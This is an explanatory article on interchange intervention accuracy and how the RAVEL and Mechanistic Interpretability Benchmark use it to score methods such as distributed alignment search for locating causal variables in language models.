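# Interchange intervention accuracy as the scoring rule of interpretability benchmarks

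## What is interchange intervention accuracy?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score for one kind of explanation of neural networks. Such an explanation consists of a small algorithm that the network allegedly carries out and a claim about where in the network each quantity in that algorithm is represented. To test the explanation, a researcher takes part of the network's internal state from a run on one input, puts it into a run on another input, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. IIA is the share of these trials in which it does.

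The score comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Two of the field's benchmarks, RAVEL (2024) and one track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025), use it or a close variant to rank methods.

### A network and a causal model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called hidden vectors. The most important here is the residual stream, a vector at each token that every layer in turn reads and adds to. Alpaca, the seven-billion-parameter model that Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied in *Interpretability at Scale*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the vector at each token.

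Researchers can read each of these numbers exactly and overwrite any of them during a computation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody has such access. But the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers can't tell just by reading the vector which part of it, if any, stands for a digit or a country.

The other side of the comparison is a causal model, which is a set of named variables, each with a rule that sets its value from those of other variables. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses one that adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. Four of its variables hold the ones digit and the tens digit of each number. A fifth, the carry, is 1 when the two ones digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. (The main text of *MIB* has "greater than 10", which would wrongly leave out 5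 + 5; the appendix gives the correct condition.) The last digit of the answer is the sum of the ones digits with any ten dropped. The rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

The carry is the interesting variable because it appears in neither the question nor the answer. A network that adds correctly might compute a carry or reach the same sums by a different method, and a researcher cannot determine which from its correct answers alone.

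### One trial

Each trial uses two inputs. The network runs on the base input, here 17+25. The counterfactual input (sometimes called the source), here 30+47, supplies the value to swap in.

On 17+25, the causal model adds the ones digits to get 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens come to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. On 30+47, the ones digits sum to 7, so the carry is 0. If we run the causal model on 17+25 again but fix the carry to 0, its value on 30+47, the last digit is still 2. The tens now come to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the causal model outputs 32.

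The network undergoes a matching intervention. Suppose a researcher claims that the carry is stored in two particular features of the residual stream at the token for the second number. (Features are defined below; for now, they can be treated as two numbers in the vector.) The researcher runs the network on 30+47 and records those two values. The researcher then runs it on 17+25, replaces the two values with the recorded ones, changes nothing else, and lets the remaining layers run. The trial succeeds if the network outputs 32.

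An interchange intervention means running a model on the base input while fixing one internal part to the value it takes on the counterfactual input. The model can be either the neural network or the high-level causal model proposed to explain it.

This example is useful because 32 is the correct answer to neither sum. Features with no influence on the output would leave the answer at 42. Features that encoded the whole second problem would change it to 77, and features that encoded the answer's tens digit instead of the carry should change it to 72. Only features that behave like a carry give 32. Even so, Mueller and colleagues count a single match as one piece of evidence for the claim, and many pairs are less informative than this one. With 18+36 as the counterfactual input, for instance, the carry is 1 in both sums, so the predicted answer is still 42. Such a trial can detect features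 that transfer too much information, but features with no influence on the output would pass it.

### From trials to a score

IIA is the average over many pairs:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b)\;=\;\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of input pairs, with $b$ the base input and $c$ the counterfactual input. $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model and $X$ one of its variables; $\mathcal{N}$ is the network and $\Pi$ the feature that supposedly carries $X$. The subscript $X\leftarrow X(c)$ means "with $X$ fixed to the value it takes on $c$", and likewise for $\Pi$. The bracket is worth 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. (Mueller and colleagues print the sum without dividing by the number of pairs, but what they report is the proportion.)

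If the base and counterfactual inputs are always the same, the interventions change nothing, and IIA measures only how often the network's answers match the causal model's. IIA therefore adds to a behavioural test only when the two inputs differ.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes logical AND by way of two hidden numbers:

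$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1, and it is right on all four possible inputs. In the causal model, the variables $V_1$ and $V_2$ copy the first and second inputs, and the output is True when both are true. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ encodes $V_1$ and $h_2$ encodes $V_2$.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the counterfactual input is (1, 0), and the first variable is swapped. In the causal model, $V_1$ becomes true and $V_2$ was already true, so the output is True. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.5, so the total is 0.95 and the output is False. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, so the two variables give 32 trials, and the network's output differs from the causal model's on six of them. IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%, even though the network gives the correct output on all four inputs.

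The original formula averages over every ordered pair of inputs. This is feasible with four inputs but impractical for most real tasks. The arithmetic data in MIB, for example, contain about 75,000 prompts, which would make more than five billion pairs. In practice, researchers score a sample, and MIB fixes its pairs in advance so that every method is tested on the same ones. A language model outputs a probability for every token, but the comparison usually keeps only the most probable answer. A trial in which the network gives 32 slightly more probability than any other answer therefore counts as much as one in which it gives 32 nearly all the probability.

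### Why the values come from real inputs

Researchers also overwrite internal values by setting them to zero, replacing them with an average, adding random noise, or adding a fixed "steering" vector that pushes the output in a chosen direction. Activation patching is a loose name for many of these methods, including interchange interventions, in which the new value comes from an actual run on another input. Mueller and colleagues, like several groups before them, prefer interchange interventions because they set each component only to values that it "would *actually realize*".

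One reason for the preference is that a recorded value has an interpretation, which a made-up vector lacks. The carry in 30+47 is 0, so if the researcher's claim is right, whatever the two features hold on that input must stand for 0, and the causal model can predict what should follow. Geiger and colleagues make this requirement part of the theory. In an interchange analysis, an internal value corresponds to a value of a causal variable only if some input produces it.

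The other reason is that invented values can put a network into states that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues consider a hidden vector that has the same value on every input. Swapping it between inputs changes nothing, so it plays no part in telling one input from another. Adding a steering vector to it may still change the output a great deal. They think such an intervention can show how to control the network without showing how it reasons.

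Using values that the network actually produces does not remove the problem entirely, since an intervention may combine values that never occur together. In the AND network above, the failed trial combined $h_1 = 0.45$ with $h_2 = 0.5$, a pair that no input produces.

### Featurizers and features

So far a feature has been one or a few numbers in a hidden vector. There is little reason to expect a network to store a carry this way, since networks often use the same neuron for several concepts and may spread one concept over many neurons. The remedy is to change the vector's coordinates before swapping.

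A featurizer is an invertible map $\mathcal{F}$ from the hidden vector to new coordinates, and a feature $\Pi$ is a chosen set of those coordinates. The swap applies $\mathcal{F}$ to the base and counterfactual vectors, copies the coordinates in $\Pi$ from the counterfactual into the base, leaves the other base coordinates unchanged, and applies $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ to return to the network's own coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the featurizer an "alignment function" and reserves one block of coordinates for activity that is irrelevant to the causal variables. An alignment is the claim being tested, that a particular causal variable corresponds to a particular feature at a particular place in the network.

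Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what a change of coordinates can do, with another small network for AND. This one rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, swapping the first variable makes the causal model output True. The base vector is (−0.34, 0.94) and the counterfactual vector is (0.60, 1.28). Swapping $h_1$ directly gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs False.

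If the researcher undoes the rotation before the swap, the two vectors become (0, 1) and (1, 1). The swap gives (1, 1), and rotating forward gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the network outputs True. Every other trial in the unrotated coordinates also succeeds, so IIA is 100%. The network and the causal model are the same in both tests, and the first test failed only because the researcher swapped values along the wrong axes. A low score is therefore evidence against an alignment, and it is evidence against the algorithm only to the extent that the search for alignments was good.

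### How the compared methods find features

The benchmarks repeatedly use five ways of choosing the featurizer and the feature. The crudest, the full-vector baseline, swaps every coordinate of the vector without transforming it first. This can succeed when the vector carries a single relevant quantity, but when two causal variables share a vector, it swaps both, and the output is wrong whenever only one should have changed.

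Desiderata-based masking (DBM), also known as differential binary masking, keeps the existing coordinates and learns which of them to swap. Each coordinate gets a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 takes the counterfactual value and 0 keeps the base value. Training adjusts the mask so that the network's output after the swap better matches the causal model's, and a temperature setting gradually forces the mask values towards 0 or 1.

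The next two methods give DBM new coordinates to choose from. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the hidden vectors vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each hidden vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Neither method uses the causal model, so neither indicates which direction or feature might be the carry, and Mueller and colleagues use DBM to pick them out. Because a featurizer has to be invertible and an SAE reproduces its input only approximately, they also add back the part of the base vector that the SAE did not reproduce.

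Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper with the rotation example, learns the coordinates themselves. Its featurizer is a rotation, $\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{h}) = Q^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, and the feature is the first $k$ of the new coordinates. In other words, DAS looks for a $k$-dimensional subspace of the hidden vector that behaves like the causal variable when swapped. Training starts from random directions and lowers the loss

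$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(b,c)}\mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b),\;\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\Big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the answer that the causal model predicts. For the pair worked through above, the loss is small when the network, after the swap, gives high probability to 32. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout, and only $Q$ changes. The researcher chooses $k$. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues set it to 16; for the attributes of cities in their RAVEL task, they use an eighth of the residual stream.

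The DAS loss has almost the same form as the IIA formula, but it replaces the count of matches with a smooth substitute that gradient descent can minimise. DBM trains on the same kind of objective, with a mask in place of a rotation. PCA and SAEs, which MIB classes as unsupervised, obtain their coordinates without supervision, but the choice among those coordinates still uses the causal model's predictions. The full-vector baseline is the only one of the five methods that involves no training on interchange interventions before the test.

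### Exact agreement

If the network and the causal model agree on every permitted intervention, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. The permitted interventions cover every base input, counterfactual input and causal variable, including swaps of several variables at once with values from different inputs. Informally, someone could use the small algorithm in place of the network and correctly predict both the network's ordinary answers and its answers under any of these swaps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) likewise interprets a perfect IIA of 1 for all variables as meaning that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models.

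A computer can check the relation completely on a toy problem. Geiger and colleagues set by hand the weights of a network that takes four shapes, each one of three kinds, and decides whether the first two and the last two both match or both differ. The causal model has a variable for each pair, recording whether it matches. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and counterfactual for swapping either variable alone, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate inputs. The network agrees with the causal model on all of them. Such a check is not feasible for a trained language model, so a score of 1 on a sample of pairs is evidence for the relation but does not prove it.

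The test also needs a hypothesis. Researchers first state an algorithm, then search the network for it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where". IIA scores what the search finds, so it can only evaluate algorithms that researchers have already thought of.

### Where the score came from

The interchange intervention dates from 2020, when Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used it on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jesse Vig and colleagues carried out similar swaps that year. In 2021 Geiger and co-authors tied the operation to the existing theory of causal abstraction by showing that a causal model abstracts a network when matching swaps have equivalent effects in both. Trained networks rarely meet this all-or-nothing condition, so the 2022 paper with the first AND network defined the percentage of matching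 trials as a measure of partial success. The paper's main purpose was to use interchange interventions to train networks to have a chosen causal structure.

Until 2023, researchers searched for alignments by brute force over groups of neurons. DAS replaced this with learned subspaces. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task like the one with the four shapes and looked for the two match variables in its first layer. The best alignment from brute-force search reached an IIA of 0.60, while the best from DAS reached 1.00 on the pairs used to train the rotation.

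Wu and colleagues then extended the method to Alpaca, with a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, which it got right 85% of the time, and compared four causal models of how it might do so. The two based on checking the price against a bound scored 0.85 or higher. The other two, one of which compares the price with the midpoint of the range, peaked at around 0.72. A random rotation scored about 0.50 for the first two and about 0.60 for the others, so only scores above those levels were informative.

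That study used one method to compare different hypotheses. RAVEL and MIB instead fix the causal model and compare methods for finding its variables. They count a method as better if its IIA is higher.

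## How does RAVEL score a method?

RAVEL, the earlier of the two benchmarks, stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it to compare several families of feature-finding methods that nobody had yet benchmarked against one another. An attribute is a fact about an entity, such as the continent a city lies in, and two attributes are entangled if changing one inside the network also changes the other. A method does well on RAVEL if it finds a feature that carries one attribute and none of the others.

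### Entities, attributes and prompts

The dataset has five types of entity and 23 attributes.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, gender, country of birth, year of birth, year of the award |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation, definition |
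| Physical object | 563 | 60 | color, texture, size, biological category |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | industry, work location, duty, gender bias |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. The time zone allows a good guess at the country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are much less related, but both are given as numbers in the same format.

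Most prompts ask for an attribute by stopping just before its value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some format the question as structured data, and some start with worked examples about other cities. Other prompts, taken from Wikipedia, mention an entity without asking for any of its attributes. The base input always asks for an attribute. The counterfactual input may ask for the same attribute, a different one or none at all.

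A counterfactual input can be useful even if it doesn't contain a question, because the swap takes place in the residual stream at the entity's last token. Models like the one in this study compute the vector at each token from that token and the ones before it. In "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at "Paris" therefore can't depend on the later words that specify the attribute. The information about Paris stored in that vector has to be usable for many possible questions.

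### Unseen entities and unseen wordings

RAVEL tests generalization in two ways. In the Entity setting, it uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, with the same prompt templates throughout. A country feature fitted on some cities must work on others. In the Context setting, it divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same, so the feature must work in prompts with new wording.

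The two settings differ in how much a method can gain from memorizing entities. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from a hidden vector. In the Context setting, where every test entity also appeared in the training data, accuracy was 0.99 or higher for all 23 attributes. On entities that were not in the training data, it was 0.78 for a city's country, 0.18 for its latitude and 0.00 for a verb's past tense.

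RAVEL also filters the data for each network, so that a method doesn't lose points because the network itself gets a fact wrong. For Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, it keeps the entities and templates on which the model is most accurate. This leaves 2,800 entities, including 800 of the 3,552 cities. Some wrong answers remain, since the model's accuracy on the filtered data is between 94.3% and 97.1%, depending on the entity type.

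### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

To test whether a method has found the continent feature, a researcher runs the network on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the candidate feature's value at "Tokyo". The researcher then runs the network on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value at "Paris" with the recorded one. The trial succeeds if the output changes from "Europe" to "Asia". The Cause score is the share of trials in which the target attribute changes as it should.

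The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should not change the answer. If the network still answers "French", the trial counts as a success for the Iso (isolation) score. If it answers "Japanese", the supposed continent feature also carries the language. Swapping a language feature should instead change the language answer to "Japanese" and leave the continent answer as "Europe".

In symbols, let $\Pi_A$ be the feature that a method proposes for attribute $A$. Let $E$ be the entity in the base input $b$ and $E'$ the entity in the counterfactual input $c$, and write $A_E$ for the correct value of $A$ for $E$. If the entity type has $k$ attributes, then

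$$\mathrm{Cause}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{\,b\text{ asks for }A}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow\Pi_A(c)}(b)=A_{E'}\big]\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\mathbb{E}_{\,b\text{ asks for }B}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow\Pi_A(c)}(b)=B_{E}\big]\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A)+\mathrm{Iso}(A)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the type of pair written beneath it. A method's score for cities is its mean Disentangle score over the six city attributes, and its overall score is the mean of its scores for the five entity types.

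### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods, making the swaps at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. Most of the methods are described in the previous section. The additional method, relaxed linear adversarial probing (RLAP), searches for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. Scores are percentages.

| Method | Entity | Context | Training signal |
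|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | none |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | none |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | none |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | attribute values |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | answers expected after a swap |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | answers expected after a swap |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | answers expected after a swap |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | answers expected after a swap |

"None" is not quite accurate for PCA and the SAE, because Huang and colleagues chose among their coordinates by training a linear classifier to predict each attribute and keeping the coordinates with large enough weights. MIB uses DBM for this step, so these methods did not get the same help in the two benchmarks. PCA usually did best with the largest set of coordinates, which may be why it scored about the same as swapping the full vector.

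The methods trained on interventions generally scored higher, although RLAP beat plain DBM by about one point in the Context setting. The test scores come from single runs, so a gap that small is weak evidence of a difference. Multi-task DAS beat plain DAS by eight points in the same setting, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Training for isolation

Plain DAS, as Huang and colleagues ran it, trains only on pairs in which the base input is a prompt for the target attribute. To learn a country feature, it trains on prompts about the country Paris is in, adjusting the subspace until swapping in its value from an input about Tokyo makes the model output "Japan". A subspace that carried over everything about Tokyo would also produce "Japan", and the loss does not penalize this.

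Multi-task DAS adds the missing pairs. Write $\ell_B(y)$ for the average cross-entropy between the answer $y$ and the network's output after a swap of $\Pi_A$, on base inputs that ask for $B$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(A)=\ell_A(A_{E'})+\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\ell_B(B_E)$$

The first term of the multi-task DAS loss is the plain DAS loss. The second term penalizes the country feature when swapping it makes the network output that people in Paris speak Japanese. The two terms have the same weights as Cause and Iso in the Disentangle score, so the method trains on a smooth version of that score. Multi-task DBM does the same with a mask.

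The results for cities in the Entity setting show where the improvement came from.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| SAE | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

The multi-task version of DAS scored 38 points higher than plain DAS on Iso and 16 points lower on Cause. Intervening on its features changes the target attribute less often, but it also changes the other attributes far less often. The SAE scores higher than PCA because intervening on its features mostly leaves the model's answers unchanged. For a city's language, for example, the SAE scores 91.8 on Iso and 5.0 on Cause.

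Feature size produces a similar trade-off. Huang and colleagues varied it from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions, and larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. This is expected, since a larger subspace transfers more of what the network has stored about Tokyo, whether or not it concerns the target attribute.

For verbs, the extra training didn't help in the Entity setting. Multi-task DAS scored 90.2 on Iso but only 8.8 on Cause. This gave it a Disentangle score of 49.5, which is below plain DAS at 51.8 and close to what a feature that does nothing would get. Its past-tense feature produced the expected change in 1.2% of trials. The network presumably derives a verb's past tense and third-person form from the verb's identity, so there may be little to swap separately for each form.

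### Attributes that no method separated

When plain DAS learned a feature for a city's country, intervening on that feature also changed the city's language, and a feature learned for language also changed the country. The same happened with latitude and longitude. Multi-task DAS was trained to separate these pairs and still could not isolate them, although it could separate language from continent. Huang and colleagues found the same difficult pairs with all five of their supervised methods: RLAP, DBM, DAS and the two multi-task versions.

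The RAVEL paper allows that a low score may reflect the network rather than a flaw in the method. If Llama2-7B stores country and language together, no feature can score 1 on both Cause and Iso for either attribute, and a faithful method should fall short. Nobody knows in advance how separable a network's attributes are, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The score can still rank methods on the same network, assuming a faithful method can't separate attributes that the network doesn't.

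The agreement between five methods with different training objectives makes this reading more plausible, but all five search for a set of neurons or a linear subspace at a single token. Attributes that seem inseparable there could still be separable with a nonlinear featurizer or across several tokens. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the single-token restriction with a method that selects its own tokens. On a newer model, Llama3-8B, this method again learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, but its features were still linear.

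The two pairs may also have different explanations. Countries and languages are correlated, so a network could save space by storing them together. This can't be the reason for latitude and longitude, which are much less correlated, but their answers do have the same format.

Swapping the continent feature that plain DAS found also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Part of this entanglement comes from the answer format, since most time zones in RAVEL have names like "Europe/Paris", which begin with the continent.

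### How the scores relate to IIA

RAVEL's three scores implicitly use a simple causal model, although the formulas don't mention one and none of the scores is called IIA. The model has one variable for each attribute of the entity and one for the attribute that the prompt asks about, and it outputs the value of the attribute asked about. If we set the continent variable for Paris to its value for Tokyo, the model outputs "Asia" when the prompt asks for the continent and "French" when it asks for the language. RAVEL counts these same answers as correct. Cause is therefore IIA on the pairs whose prompts ask for the target attribute, and Iso is IIA on the rest, averaged so that each of the other attributes counts equally.

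Sun and colleagues later described each RAVEL trial as having a single expected answer. If the base input asks for Albert Einstein's field and the counterfactual input mentions Marie Curie, the expected answer is "chemistry" when the target attribute is the field and "physics" when it is the birth year. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which applies multi-task DAS to the languages of cities, describes the training as maximizing IIA for language while leaving answers about other attributes unchanged.

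The Disentangle score differs from plain IIA in how it weights the attributes. It gives the target attribute half the weight, whereas plain IIA would give it a sixth if the prompts covered each of the six city attributes equally often.

The lookup model also specifies much less than the addition algorithm in the previous section. It has no intermediate steps, and it doesn't specify how the network finds the country Paris is in. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA in general uses only a causal model's output after the intervention. For RAVEL, they replace the model with a one-line rule that gives the counterfactual entity's answer if the prompt asks for the attribute being swapped, and the base entity's answer otherwise. A high RAVEL score is therefore evidence about where the network stores an attribute and how separately from other attributes,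 but not about how the network retrieves it.

### RAVEL in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used RAVEL mostly to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and to test new methods for finding subspaces. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made it one of eight metrics they used to evaluate more than 200 SAEs. Their version covers three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. They replaced the original linear classifier for choosing SAE features with a multi-task mask, trained on 7,000 interventions split equally between Cause and Iso. To estimate what is achievable, they also trained multi-task DAS and a mask together, which reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. These scores are not comparable with the 48.6 in the original table because the attributes and the selection step differ.

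*AdaptiveK* (2025) and *C$^{2}$R* (2026) both use RAVEL to evaluate new kinds of SAE. The new training rule in *C$^{2}$R* left the score roughly unchanged, which the paper takes as a sign that the attributes remain separable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a Cause score of 0.698, an Iso score of 0.736 and a Disentangle score of 0.717 for one of the SAEs it compares.

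In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench version five times on the same SAE with different random seeds to check how repeatable the scores are. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the Disentangle score and 0.019 for Cause. Because Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, Iso must have fallen by about as much as Cause rose. The mask apparently settled at a different point on the trade-off each time. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each. The designs could be told apart by their Disentangle scores, but a different design had the highest Cause score for each training seed. It is harder to establish whether the score tracks the quality of the features, because Chanin's synthetic data, in which the true features are known, contain no cities or languages to test.

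Sun and colleagues used RAVEL to test their subspace method, HyperDAS, in which a second network takes a description of an attribute and selects both the tokens and the subspace to swap. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS had an average Disentangle score of 84.7, against 76.0 for multi-task DAS. Because HyperDAS received the base prompt as well as the target attribute, it could have learned to make an effective swap when the prompt named that attribute and no swap otherwise. This would do well on both Cause and Iso without isolating any attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented it by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute, and they warn that training can push powerful supervised methods to "hack" such evaluations.

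Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL's cities as one of the tasks in MIB, and Muratore and Mathis tested their method on that version of RAVEL.

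## How does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark score a method?

In its causal variable track, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) supplies the causal models and uses IIA to score how well a method finds their variables inside a language model. A separate track ranks methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task. RAVEL covers only facts about entities, whereas MIB adds tasks in which the network has to work out an answer, such as a sum or the letter of the right choice.

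*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the four trained language models used in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) as GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, so a low score can't simply mean that the model is unable to do the task.

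### The supplied causal models

The multiple-choice task, MCQA, needs no outside knowledge. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks what color it is, and offers four choices: A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. brown. The causal model first finds the position of the matching color in the list (fourth), then reads off the letter at that position (D). Its two variables are the answer position and the answer token.

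The answer position and the answer token are easy to confuse because in an ordinary question the fourth choice always has the letter D. Suppose the counterfactual input asks about a red cup and offers P. red, Q. blue, R. green, S. pink. Its answer position is 1 and its answer token is P. If a researcher fixes the answer position in the box question to 1, the causal model outputs A, the letter of the first choice in that question. If the researcher instead fixes the answer token to P, the model outputs P, even though no choice in the box question has that letter. A feature that carries the letter would therefore fail when tested as a feature for the position.

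MIB applies the same two variables to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions with four choices each. Finding the right choice in ARC also requires some knowledge of science.

For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry, and the causal model is described in the first section. For RAVEL, MIB keeps the continent, country and language attributes of cities. It replaces the Cause, Iso and Disentangle scores with plain IIA and uses the lookup model from the previous section.

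The remaining task is indirect object identification (IOI). A network reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The repeated name, John, is the subject, and the answer is the other name. The causal model has one variable for the subject's token, "John", and one for the subject's position, which records that John was the second of the two names in the opening clause. Either variable would be enough to rule out John as the answer.

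| Task | Causal variables | Training examples | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA | answer position, answer token | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC, easy questions | answer position, answer token | 2,251 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Addition | carry | 34,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| RAVEL | continent, country, language | 100,000 | 1,000 | not listed |
| IOI | subject position, subject token | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

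### What an entrant submits

An entrant chooses a task, a network and a variable, and proposes where the network stores that variable. According to Mueller and colleagues, the entrant can do this at every layer, each time specifying a hidden vector, a featurizer and a set of features. The vector may come from the residual stream or from the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.

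The entrant submits the claim as files uploaded to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Arad and colleagues list three files that every entry needs: the trained featurizer, its trained inverse, and the indices of the coordinates that supposedly carry the variable. Someone with a new kind of featurizer also uploads the code that loads it. The organizers' sample entry on Hugging Face, *mib-causalvariable-example*, contains a single folder of trained files for the answer position in MCQA on Gemma-2, a short script for the featurizer, and another for the choice of token.

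MIB needs that last script because the right token can differ from one prompt to the next. The script in Hugging Face's *mib-causalvariable-example / token_position.py* returns two locations in an MCQA prompt. One is the last token, where the network produces its answer. The other is the letter of the correct choice, such as the D in "D. brown". To find this letter, the script runs the causal model on the prompt and looks up the answer. (It then takes the first matching capital that stands alone, so if a question starts with "A box is brown" and the correct choice is A, the script will pick the article.)

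An entrant may thus use a problem's solution to decide where to intervene. This is legitimate for a claim like "the network stores the answer's position at the letter of the correct choice", but it makes some successes easy. For example, an entrant can swap the whole vector at that letter before the first layer, when the vector holds little except the token's identity. This in effect changes "D. brown" to "P. brown" in the prompt, so the network should answer P. The causal model predicts the same output for a swap of the answer token, even though the entrant's swap happens before the network has computed which choice is correct.

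### The pairs and the test sets

MIB fixes the counterfactual input for every base input, in both the training and test data. Entrants can train on other pairs, but they can't choose the pairs on which they are scored. Each task has several counterfactual datasets, made by changing different things about the base input.

Researchers fit a featurizer on the training examples and choose its settings on the validation examples. They can use the public test set to measure progress on their own computers. The organizers keep the private test set and run each uploaded featurizer on it, so entrants can't tune a method to those examples. In IOI, the private set also contains names and objects that aren't in the public data, which tests whether a feature for the subject works with new names.

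The MCQA test sets are small. On a dataset of 50 pairs, each pair changes the score by two percentage points, and at a true success rate of 90%, the score would have a standard error of about four points. Averaging over layers does little to reduce this error, because every layer is tested on the same questions.

### From one trial to a table entry

Each trial runs as described in the first section. Arad and colleagues call the share of successes "faithfulness", but it is IIA.

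This gives one number for each layer and counterfactual dataset. If $s_\ell$ is the IIA at layer $\ell$, averaged over the counterfactual datasets, and the network has $L$ layers, the two figures that MIB reports are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}s_\ell,\qquad \text{best}=\max_{\ell}\,s_\ell$$

The best-layer score shows whether a method can find the variable at any layer. The mean also depends on how many layers the variable can be found in. If a network computes the carry only in its middle layers and uses it soon afterwards, even a flawless method would fail at the other layers, and its mean would fall well short of 100. Nobody knows the highest possible mean for a given network and variable, so the mean is useful mainly for comparing methods on the same network.

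### Why indirect object identification has a different score

IIA depends only on which token the network ranks highest. This works badly for IOI, where the subject's token and position both make the network favor the same name. If a swap reverses one of them, the other may still keep the answer unchanged.

MIB therefore uses logits for this task. A logit is the number a network assigns to each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The causal model for IOI predicts how much higher one name's logit should be than the other's by adding the contributions of token and position.

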